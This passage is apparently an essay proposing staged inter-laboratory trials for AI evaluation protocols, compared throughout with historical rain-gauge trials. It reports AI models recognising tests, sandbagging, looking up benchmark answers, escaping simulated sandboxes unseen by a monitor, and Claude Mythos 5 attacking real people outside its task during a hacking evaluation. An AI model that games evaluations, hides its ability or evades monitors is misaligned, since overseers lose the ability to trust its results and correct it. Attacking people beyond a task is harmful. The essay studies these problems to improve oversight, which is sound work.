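The WMO's two-stage comparison of rainfall intensity gauges is a modern precedent for this move. Lanza's *Results of the WMO Laboratory Intercomparison of Rainfall Intensity Gauges* describes the indoor stage, in which laboratories used known flows of water to test 19 pairs of instruments from 18 manufacturers.

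The field stage ran from October 2007 to April 2009 at Vigna di Valle in Italy and compared 30 gauges in real rain, with four pit gauges as the reference (Vuerich, Monesi and colleagues, 2010, *The WMO Field Intercomparison of Rainfall Intensity (RI) Gauges*). Before installing the gauges that catch water, the organisers tested them again in the laboratory at Genoa. Lanza and Stagi (2009), in *High resolution performance of catching type rain gauges from the laboratory phase*, explain that this was to isolate each instrument's counting errors, making differences in the field easier to understand. For example, if a gauge counted within 1% indoors but read 8% low outdoors, counting would be an unlikely cause, and the organisers could look at the wind instead.

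The field results justified the second stage. Lanza and Gnecco (2010), in *Analysis of highly accurate rain intensity measurements from a field test site*, report that weighing and tipping-bucket gauges performed acceptably once their data had been suitably processed, but that none of the gauges that sense rain without catching it agreed well with the reference. The indoor stage could not have predicted this, because it tested gauges by pouring a known flow of water through them, and these instruments collect no water.

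Lanza and Gnecco's tolerance limits also allowed for uncertainty in the reference itself. This makes sense for AI evaluations too, because the reference will often be human judgement. Suppose the automatic grader in the software-repair test passes 122 of a random sample of 200 attempts, or 61%. Experienced programmers then review the same 200 and accept 104, or 52%. They reject 22 repairs that the grader had passed and accept four that it had failed. The gap is 9 points, with a paired standard error of 2.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

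Stage 3 could have missed this error because every laboratory used the same grader. The programmers' verdict would not be final, and a second group of reviewers could judge the same sample. If the two groups differed by 4 points, the organisers should not fail a protocol for being 3 points away from either group's figure, though a gap of 9 points would still need an explanation.

### Stage 5: adoption and rechecks

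Laboratories that adopt the new protocol should first run it alongside the old one for a period, and the number of models they test matters more than the number of months. If one model scores 74% on the old test and 61% on the new one, the gap may not be 13 points for other models. Testing ten models, from weak to strong, would show whether the gap is steady enough to join the two records. If it is not, the laboratories should publish the records separately.

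Rechecks guard against faults that develop slowly, like the leaks in Mill's old Glaisher gauges. Every six months, and after any important change to its software, each laboratory would retest one of the reference models. With s_r = 1, two runs in one laboratory should differ by less than 2.8 × s_r, or 2.8 points, in about 95% of cases. If a model's score falls from 61% to 57%, the laboratory should suspect its own set-up, since the model's weights have not changed. It should first repeat the run, because about one sound recheck in twenty will exceed the limit by chance. With two rechecks a year each, eight laboratories could expect roughly one false alarm a year between them.

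Results from old reference models cannot show whether the protocol suits new models, which may make better use of a larger token budget. Whenever a much stronger model appears, one laboratory should run it with twice the standard budget. If the score rises by more than about a point, the budget goes back to stage 2, and any new limit gets its own version number and a new period of dual running.

Horwitz allows a small field to include every available laboratory in its study, and expects laboratories that join later to show that they can perform as well as the original participants. For an AI evaluation, a new laboratory would test all the reference models before publishing any scores, and its results would have to differ from the original group's by no more than the reproducibility limit.

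## Where does the comparison with rain gauges fail?

Ward could take for granted that rain does not fall differently because somebody is measuring it, and that an inch of rain meant the same in 1890 as in 1863. People who evaluate AI models cannot make similar assumptions, because models can recognise tests and improve within months, and developers can train them on the questions. People also disagree about what some of the tests measure.

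### Models can recognise a test

A rain gauge disturbs the rain and so misses some of it, but the loss depends on physical conditions such as wind, and researchers can measure it with a pit gauge. A language model may instead react to being tested. If it behaves more carefully in tests than with real users, every laboratory will find it more careful than it is in use. In the ISO standard's notation, this difference is part of δ, the bias of the method, which cancels when laboratories compare their scores.

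Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave as usual.

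Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use when asked. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge which were which. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more likely to be an evaluation than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

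Anthropic has also looked for signs that test awareness affects what a model does. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, discussed in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator examined the model's internal activity. A grader linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. The complaint is fair, because correcting a safety score requires knowing both.

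A model that suspects a test may try to pass it, but *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that it may also comply with a harmful request more readily, because the consequences seem unreal. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they aroused the most suspicion, and sorted the runs by what the model wrote about being tested.

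| What the model wrote | Runs | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a test | 17,889 | 34.7 |
| The user is testing its abilities | 2,863 | 42.6 |
| The user is testing its safety | 3,008 | 79.8 |
| The user is testing both | 1,982 | 54.1 |
| It is in a test of some unspecified kind | 1,103 | 77.2 |

Over all these runs the model refused about 44% of the time, nine percentage points more than in the runs where it didn't mention a test. If suspicion caused the whole difference, and real users never made the model suspicious, the test would overstate its refusal rate by nine points in every laboratory that ran it.

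The second condition is doubtful, because a blatant request may cause both the suspicion and the refusal. Weighting every request equally narrows the gap between runs that mention a safety test and runs that mention no test from 45 points to 35. Zhuang and Aranguri also changed how often the model complied by inserting sentences about being tested into its reasoning. Some of the effect is therefore probably causal, although the paper contradicts itself about which sentences increased compliance.

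Other evidence is mixed. According to Bharadwaj, a safety researcher, a study by AISI and the company Goodfire found that newer open models' stated awareness of being tested inflates their safety scores. Ivanov, another researcher, quotes an Anthropic report in which suppressing one internal marker of testing moderately increased a Claude model's misbehaviour. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. The size of the bias apparently depends on the model, so laboratories cannot apply one model's correction to another.

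A fixed reference model does not help here, because it will recognise the test equally well in every laboratory. Making tests harder to recognise is more promising. Ivanov says he has built safety tests that models could not distinguish from real usage data. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked, which suggests that such work should start with making the task plausible. A test that no model can recognise would be the closest equivalent to a pit gauge. But a newer model might spot a clue that older models had missed, so laboratories would have to check the test again with each generation of models.

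A bad result is still worth having when the model can recognise the test. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its task during an AISI hacking evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the evaluation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks nothing is real. A bad result therefore counts for more than a good one, because a model may behave well only because it has recognised the test.

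### Models can outgrow a test during the trial

The British gauge trials ran for 27 years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizons of AI models are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two.

Suppose every task in a shared evaluation takes a skilled person about eight hours, and the best model solves half the tasks when the trial begins. Suppose also that each doubling of the time horizon doubles the odds of success.

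| Months after the start | Best model's time horizon (hours) | Its score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 50 |
| 6 | 25 | 76 |
| 12 | 81 | 91 |
| 24 | 813 | 99 |

After two years the laboratories' results might agree almost perfectly, but only because the best models solved nearly every task. The evaluation would then no longer distinguish between those models.

Evaluators already have this problem. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release, hoping for a quick upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set a limit with those tasks. METR relied partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks.

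The comparison of 27 years with 3.6 months is a little unfair, though, because Ward spent most of his time waiting for rain, which he could not speed up. AI laboratories can run thousands of attempts at once if they can pay for them. The American, British and Singaporean institutes finished their first joint test within two months, including tracing their disagreements. A trial with two months of screening and two rounds of comparison lasting two months each would take half a year.

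Harder tasks would also stay useful for longer. If the best model solved 20% of the tasks at the start instead of 50%, then under the same assumptions the best model would solve 44% after six months and 72% after a year. But weaker reference models might then score close to zero, and scores that low show little about how well laboratories agree. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would avoid this.

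Fixed reference models are most useful against this difficulty because they don't improve during the trial, so a second round of comparison is a fair test of the revised protocol. The lessons laboratories learn from them also go out of date, but more slowly than the scores of the best models. A rule for extracting an answer from a reply should last for years, though a token limit may not.

### Developers can train on the questions

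Symons could publish a plan of Ward's lawn without affecting the rain that later fell there. But if a laboratory publishes its tasks, the next generation of models may be trained on them, because developers train models on huge collections of text from the internet. Researchers call this contamination, and it can allow a model to recall an answer that it could not have worked out.

Some models also look for the answers during the test. On BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find the benchmark's answers online and decrypt the evaluation data, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. AISI has caught models trying to cheat in its capability tests, and treats its counts as minimums because its monitor may miss some attempts.

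A trial between laboratories would be better at revealing cheating than contamination. If one laboratory blocks the internet and another does not, only the second will give the model credit for answers it looked up, and the scores will differ. Contamination happens before any of the laboratories starts work, so their scores will all be too high by the same amount.

The usual remedy is to write fresh tasks from a fixed recipe that specifies, for example, their source, their length and how experts check them. Fresh tasks may turn out harder or easier than the old ones, so a drop in a model's score does not prove that the model had seen the old ones. A reference model can help distinguish between these explanations if its training finished before either set of tasks existed. The scores below are invented.

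| | Old public tasks (%) | Fresh tasks (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older reference model | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| New model | 80 | 65 | 15 |

The reference model cannot have seen either set, so its two-point drop suggests the fresh tasks are slightly harder. The new model dropped by 15 points, which leaves 13 points that difficulty does not explain. With 500 tasks in each set, the standard error of that 13-point gap is at most about 4.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The calculation assumes the fresh tasks are harder by the same amount for both models.

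Fresh tasks make it harder for laboratories to agree. In the second round of the last section's invented trial, the reproducibility limit was 3.2 points. If each laboratory used its own fresh set, and the sets varied in difficulty with a standard deviation of two points, the variance would rise from 1.33 to 5.33 and the limit to about 6.5 points. The protocol would then fail a five-point requirement, although nobody had made a mistake. The laboratories could avoid this by sharing one fresh set each season and running the reference models on each new set to measure its difficulty.

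AI may not yet be much help with the hardest part of writing these tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models might still write first drafts for people to check, because producing more tasks from an existing design is easier than designing an evaluation. Checking matters, as the many faulty problems in the first version of FrontierMath showed.

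A fixed recipe also doesn't stop a developer from training a model for the test. If a company trains its model on thousands of software repairs like those in the test, the model will do well on new ones too. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the model may have become better at repairing software. But it would be a mistake to read its score as evidence of some wider ability that it wasn't trained for.

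### What does a score measure?

An inch of rain is the water that would cover level ground one inch deep if none drained away or evaporated. Two observers might disagree about how much had fallen, but not about what they were trying to measure. "Dangerous capability" and "honesty" have no such definition. Whether a test measures what its name suggests is a question of construct validity. It has to be settled before trueness, because nobody can say how far a score is from the real value without first deciding what that value is.

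AISI's work on monitoring shows how much a result can depend on the definition. The institute told models to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach) while a monitor watched their actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts. That figure excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused as often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of the runs there ended in an undetected escape.

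The 45% is closer to a measure of what the model can do, while the 16% also depends on whether it complies. Laboratories could agree exactly on either number, but they could not use a trial to decide which one should be called "dangerous".

Even a well-defined score may lack a scale with equal units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has nothing like degrees Celsius, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Suppose three models score 20%, 40% and 60% on one test, and 5%, 10% and 40% on a harder one. Both tests rank the models in the same order, but the steps between them are equal on the first test, while on the second a small step is followed by a large one. Twenty millimetres of rain, by contrast, is twice as much as ten in any working gauge. Lewis accepts that scores can usually rank models. That may be enough for a buyer choosing between two of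 them, but showing that progress is speeding up requires a scale with equal units.

Human baselines provide a unit with some meaning outside the test. METR's time horizon turns a percentage into hours of skilled work, which a reader can picture. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how uncertainty about the human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

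An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number leaves the trend unchanged, just as a steady undercatch does with rain. It matters more for the level. A reported horizon of ten hours could really be anywhere from about four to 23 hours, and at the current rate of progress, horizons take more than four months to grow by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks. If it had, the trend might be distorted as well.

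Hours of work also differ in kind. Newsroom America reports that METR found models weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding in its latest tests. In one test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that can do eight hours of programming may fail at eight hours of deciding what to research, so a protocol should name the kind of work as well as its length.

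Another solution is to ask a narrower question, as Symons's observers did when they replaced "rainy days" with days of at least 0.01 inch of rain. This lost some of the phrase's ordinary meaning, since 0.01 inch of rain hardly disrupts a day, but they could all count such days. Evaluators can do the same with a word like "honesty", provided that they give the narrower measure a narrower name.

### Laboratories can agree on a score that is too low

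Gauges a foot above the ground agree with one another but still miss some of the rain. AI laboratories can likewise agree on a result that is too low if none of them draws out a model's full ability. In AISI's hacking tests, laboratories using the lower token limit would all have found a time horizon of about two hours, while the higher limit gave 14 hours.

A standard protocol might even make this worse. Li and colleagues give an example from measuring evaluation awareness. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions after trying them out on GPT-4.1, then used the same five for every model. When Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, AUROC rose by up to 0.08. Laboratories that shared the original five would have got consistent results but underestimated some models' evaluation awareness.

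They solved this by standardising how they chose the questions. For each model, they set aside a fifth of the transcripts, tried every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20 (21,699 in all), and kept the best one. Other laboratories could repeat that procedure exactly, even though it leads to different questions for different models. A capability evaluation could search for the best prompt or scaffold in the same way. The search would need its own set of tasks, because choosing a prompt on the tasks used for the final score would inflate that score.

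More troublingly, a model might hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, AISI had found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but had no evidence that they tried it spontaneously.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks METR made on OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about anything that might make the results misleading. The review helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and it also caught many cases of cheating.

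That method is probably weaker now, because a model that can solve harder problems without writing out its working leaves a reviewer less to read. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The figure was no more than six minutes for the models that AISI had tested earlier.

Laboratories can test their own methods on a model with a known flaw. AISI tried ten ways of detecting sandbagging in an "auditing game", in which investigators have to find a flaw that someone else has planted. A trial could use such a model the way chemists use a sample to which they have added a known amount of a substance. Suppose an open model solves 60% of the tasks, and the organisers train a copy of it to solve only 30% unless a laboratory draws out the rest. If a laboratory using the protocol gets 57% from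 the copy, it has recovered 27 of the 30 hidden points, or 90%. If every laboratory gets 31%, the organisers know that they have all missed almost all of the hidden ability, even though their results agree.

Something similar has worked for evaluation awareness. In an experiment described in *A Calibrated Instrument*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in tests as it did with real users. The adjustment needs access to the model's weights, which outside laboratories seldom have for the strongest models. A planted flaw may also be simpler than one that develops on its own, so a method that finds planted flaws may still miss others.

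Human baselines give a little protection against scores that are too low. If skilled people can solve a task and every model fails it, somebody should check whether the task has a fault that affects only the models, such as a missing tool. If people fail it too, the fault may lie in the task itself. But neither result shows how much a model could do with a better scaffold, so a laboratory should report a capability score as a minimum. A buyer can use a minimum, but a regulator who needs to know what a model cannot do will still have the problem that METR had with Mythos 5.

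### The case for trying a capability evaluation

Capability evaluations are reasonable candidates for a staged trial when a computer can check the answers and new tasks are easy to find. The 500-task evaluation of software repair is a good example. Developers report new faults in public software every day, so organisers could build fresh sets from faults reported after the reference models were trained. Each fault comes with a repair that programmers have accepted, and organisers could time other programmers on a sample of the tasks.

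Evaluation awareness should also do less damage here than in a safety evaluation. A model that suspects its programming is being tested will usually still try to repair the program, and if it tries harder than usual, its score will be closer to the maximum that the laboratory wants to measure. The main danger is a score that is too low. Stage 2 could reduce this danger by testing larger budgets and better scaffolds, and trying the finished protocol on a model trained to hold back would show whether it could draw out a hidden ability.

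A successful trial would let people compare scores from different laboratories for the same kind of work at the same budget. It wouldn't justify calling the result a measure of "general intelligence" or of the ability to do research.

### The narrower case for a safety evaluation

Safety evaluations are a harder case because people want to know how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. A trial can still be worthwhile if the behaviour is specific and easy to recognise. In June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, which tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. AISI based it on how real users ask this, in five languages and in both text and speech.

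A reader can usually tell from the reply whether the system admitted to being an AI, although laboratories would need a rule for grading evasive answers. They could therefore check their graders against human judgement in each language. The organisers could train a reference model to deny being an AI only when the question comes midway through a long personal conversation. If eight laboratories all passed that model, their protocol would have missed the flaw even though their results agreed.

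Using real users' wording should make the test harder for a model to recognise, but the model may still not treat it as an ordinary conversation. If a model wrongly denies being an AI in the test, other laboratories can confirm it, but a model that always tells the truth there has only passed a test of disclosure, which is much narrower than honesty.

Broad audits that look for hidden bad intentions are poor candidates for side-by-side trials for now. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that evaluations provide "much lower signal now", though he is unsure how much lower. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Seven more laboratories running the same audit would have had the same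 reason to decline.

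## Who could run the trial, and should adoption wait for it?

Symons paid for the rainfall work himself until 1863, when he also decided to give up his salary. The British Association, a society that promoted science, then began giving him about £50 a year for extra gauges. Observers contributed about £100 in 1864, and the Royal Society once gave £100 for a temporary assistant. After about a year without a salary, Symons was "several hundred pounds the poorer", in his own words as quoted by Pedgley.

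The British Association's grants had averaged less than £100 a year. It ended them in 1875, soon after Symons announced that he had more than enough to cover his costs. Symons believed that the association wanted to force the government to pay, and he refused to let his system be "buried in an obscure corner of some Government office". The observers had to make up the difference. By about 1879, half of them paid nothing, while a seventh paid four-fifths of the costs. On average, the observers in this smaller group each paid at least ten times as much as the other contributors.

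Symons had reason to distrust government offices. When he was a clerk in the Meteorological Department, its head, Admiral FitzRoy, did not consider the study of rainfall a suitable use of official time. Working independently, Symons could keep gauge trials going for decades and exclude careless observers even though he needed their subscriptions. Volunteers also made the network affordable. Symons estimated that an official system would cost more than £12,000 a year, over a hundred times the association's average grant.

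But much of the work went undone. In 1883 Symons was still complaining that his study of rainfall before 1860 had stopped for lack of £200 or £300 a year. A plan for engineers to pay for a permanent inspector collapsed when only three supporters would sign the appeal. When he sent 3,000 circulars to members of the British Association in 1878, eight people sent money.

The organisation refused government control but was still exposed to outside interests. Symons and later Mill covered its deficits with fees for professional work, mainly estimating rainfall for water engineers and giving evidence in court or to parliamentary committees. Mill thought this work risked putting money before science. In 1910 he set up a board of nine trustees and an endowment fund, with £1,100 given or promised. The government turned down a request for money in 1913. When the organisation joined the Meteorological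 Office in 1919, the agreement protected its publications, staff and the role of its volunteers.

An AI trial should be fully funded before it starts. A round with eight laboratories takes about 60,000 attempts at a task. At a hypothetical price of £2 an attempt, that comes to £120,000, or £15,000 for each laboratory, excluding salaries. A large developer could easily afford this, but a small institute might drop out after the first round. That would be a problem because eight laboratories are barely enough to approve a good protocol.

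### Possible organisers

An organiser needs access to models, enough independence for others to trust its findings, and a way to get people to use the protocol. None of the likely organisers is strong on all three. Under the test of independence in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally.

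| Organiser | Access to models | Independence | Power to secure adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Through its members | Publicly funded, but its members also want to promote their own industries | Persuasion |
| American and British institutes (CAISI and AISI) | Often before release, by agreement with developers | Government bodies that rely on developers' cooperation | Influence on governments and buyers |
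| EU AI Office | A legal right to request it | Independent of developers, but enforces the rules that the scores would serve | Strong within the EU |
| ISO/IEC committees | None of their own | National delegations, which often include company staff | Strong once a law or contract cites the standard |
| MLCommons | Through its members and public services | An industry consortium with academic members | Moderate, because companies want comparable results |
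| Frontier Model Forum | Through the developers that belong to it | Funded by those developers | Strong among members, if they agree |

Access matters because safeguards can hide what a model can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the British institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. A laboratory with only the public version of such a model would get results that reflect both the model's skill and its safeguards.

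The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. It is part of the European Commission, which can, under the EU's AI Act, request access to a general-purpose model and fine a company that refuses. Developers can help show that they comply with the Act by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires their evaluations to be reproducible and valid. The office therefore has a good reason to want a trial, but if it ran the trial itself, developers could suspect it of designing the test to suit its rules.

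The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI would be better at publishing a finished protocol than at running the experiments. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, not how to score a model. MLCommons has more practical experience. In its MLPerf tests of computing speed, companies run the same tasks under common rules and check one another's submissions before publication. It has also published AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests.

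Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It publishes reports on evaluation practice, and its members know a great deal about getting the best from their own models. They should help choose the scaffolds and budgets for the screening stage, but they should not decide whether the protocol has passed, because each would gain from a test that suited its own models.

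The International Network is probably the best organiser. It has run three joint exercises, and several of its members can test models themselves. The American and British institutes could prepare the reference models. A university with no stake in the result could collect the scores and keep them sealed until every laboratory had finished. The ISO/IEC committee could publish the protocol if it passed the trial, and the EU AI Office could then accept results obtained with it. The Network would need a contract committing its members to both rounds of comparison, since a change of government can end a voluntary promise.

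### Guidance published in 2026

Much of the official guidance comes from NIST, the American standards institute that includes CAISI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers responded with findings on the reliability of AI agents. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* explains that a second document, AI 800-3, covers statistical models for analysing scores. These models can separate the effect of question difficulty from other variation, and a trial could use the same approach to separate the effect of each laboratory.

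In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on the NIST draft. It is written for outside evaluators who run existing tests, and it tells them to define what they are measuring, grade every model in the same way, record their settings and keep full logs. It does not cover tests of agents or of how models tend to behave, so a shared test of software repair would fall outside its scope, as would most safety evaluations.

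Two laboratories could follow this guidance and still get different scores. As a rule of thumb, evaluators should use 70–80% of a test's tasks to find the best prompt and settings, and keep the other 20–30% for the final score. Suppose each laboratory independently picks 150 final tasks at random from the same 500. Even if the model always solves the same 300 tasks and fails the other 200, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is 4.7 points. A protocol could remove this difference by giving both laboratories the same 150 tasks.

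The Network also advises evaluators to try a small set of questions, perhaps two to five, and check that the results roughly match published scores, to catch a model that is running badly. If passing means getting at least four of five questions right, a sound model that solves 80% of the test will pass 74% of the time, but a faulty copy that solves only 60% will still pass 34% of the time. A larger sample would catch more faults, but evaluators who adjust their set-up until it matches the developer's score may copy the developer's mistakes.

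NIST has also begun to test models itself. Its voluntary AI Technology Evaluation programme, announced in July 2026, starts with models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Defense One (2026) reports that the programme aims to provide a universal rubric for judging what models can do. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST keeps the test data from developers so that they cannot train models on it. Common data and scoring remove many differences between laboratories. A second institute could check that scoring for errors by grading a sample of the same replies with its own software.

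### The case for a trial first

A standard can spread long before anyone has finished testing it. Symons had developed rules for British observers by 1865, and by about 1870 people were reprinting them in both hemispheres, 20 years before the gauge trials ended. If the rules had contained a serious mistake, observers abroad would have repeated it in their own records.

Correcting an AI evaluation could be just as awkward. Suppose a regulator demands extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 50% with a budget of one million tokens. A trial later finds that this budget is too small and a larger one adds 12 points on average. A model that scored 45% would now score about 57%. If the regulator keeps the 50% line, the model needs safeguards that its developer did not plan for. If the regulator moves the line to 62%, some models will still go from below the line to above it, or the reverse,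 because the larger budget will help some models more than others. Developers who benefit from the old test will also have a reason to defend it.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works on outside investigations of AI companies, thinks even the groundwork for safety standards is missing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence first, and to publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. Published evidence would also let companies try one another's methods and make it harder for them to hire overly friendly evaluators.

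Her argument is strongest for safety evaluations, where people do not yet agree on what to measure. It is weaker for a test of software repair, which already has a fairly clear definition of success. If a standard turns out to be wrong, an AI laboratory can retest an old open model under a corrected protocol, whereas Symons could not remeasure the rain of 1863 with a better gauge. For closed models, retesting depends on the developer keeping the old weights and allowing access to them.

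### The case against waiting

Companies and governments have to make decisions before a trial can finish. The trial might take six months, and in that time a developer may release several models. Without a common test in the meantime, buyers and regulators would have to judge those models by the developers' own scores, which are hard to compare.

Evaluation methods also change quickly. When Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people in nine of 43 runs of AISI's hacking evaluation, internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests. Anthropic notes that this is no longer the case. If a trial had approved a protocol with internet access in the spring of 2026, laboratories would have had to abandon part of it within months. But a trial stage for detecting harmful side effects might have revealed the problem first.

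The most serious objection is that a single test narrows what people look for. The Network warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. Suppose that five laboratories each use a different method to look for a hidden flaw, and each method has an independent 40% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one laboratory succeeds is

1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92

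or 92%. If all five use the same method, and it either works on this flaw or does not, the chance stays at 40%. Real methods share some blind spots, so the true advantage of variety is smaller. Even so, agreeing on one method is a bad way to search for unknown problems.

In her account of good investigations, Cotra also wants investigators to try many creative ways of testing their hypotheses. A standard should therefore cover measurements that people need to compare, such as the success rate on software repair, and leave investigators free to search for flaws as they like. Once someone finds a flaw, other laboratories can agree on a protocol to measure how common it is.

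### A second opinion on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's risk assessments show why a shared measurement cannot replace an outside investigation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

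Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's second opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

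There is no contradiction in accepting a conclusion and rejecting much of the evidence for it. Suppose that a reviewer already thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is low. An assessment then reports "low risk". If it would do so 95% of the time when the risk really is low, but also 80% of the time when the risk is high, the reviewer's new estimate is

0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.914

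or 91%. The assessment has added hardly anything. If it gave false reassurance only 20% of the time, the estimate would rise to 98%. The figures are invented, but they show that a reassuring result is worth little unless somebody knows how often the method misses a real problem.

A common protocol could have helped to measure that, by having several laboratories apply Anthropic's checks to models with planted flaws and report how many flaws they missed. METR (2026) had raised the same weakness in its review of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was, because the model might recognise the tests. A protocol for capability evaluations would also have strengthened the part of the argument that Jurkovic and colleagues found most convincing, that the models could not yet cause a catastrophe.

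A trial would not have replaced the reviewers' access to Anthropic's internal report. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Under newer terms for six METR researchers, Anthropic has given up its veto but can still redact some categories of information, such as customer data, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

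More access did not settle every disagreement either. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised that threshold since its previous report. A protocol could have fixed beforehand how to measure progress towards it. Without a fixed measure, readers cannot easily tell whether a different result comes from a change in the model or in the threshold.

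Even a fixed measure would have left room for judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check which interpretation is best. A score from an agreed public protocol would give them at least one piece of evidence to examine, provided the company did not redact it too.

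### A provisional standard with an expiry date

The reasonable course for a capability evaluation is to adopt a provisional protocol during the trial, with a version number and an expiry date one year away. Symons worked in much the same way, publishing national rainfall figures for Britain and recommending gauges throughout the trials. But he set no date for withdrawing gauges that did badly, and makers were still selling some of the old patterns in 1921.

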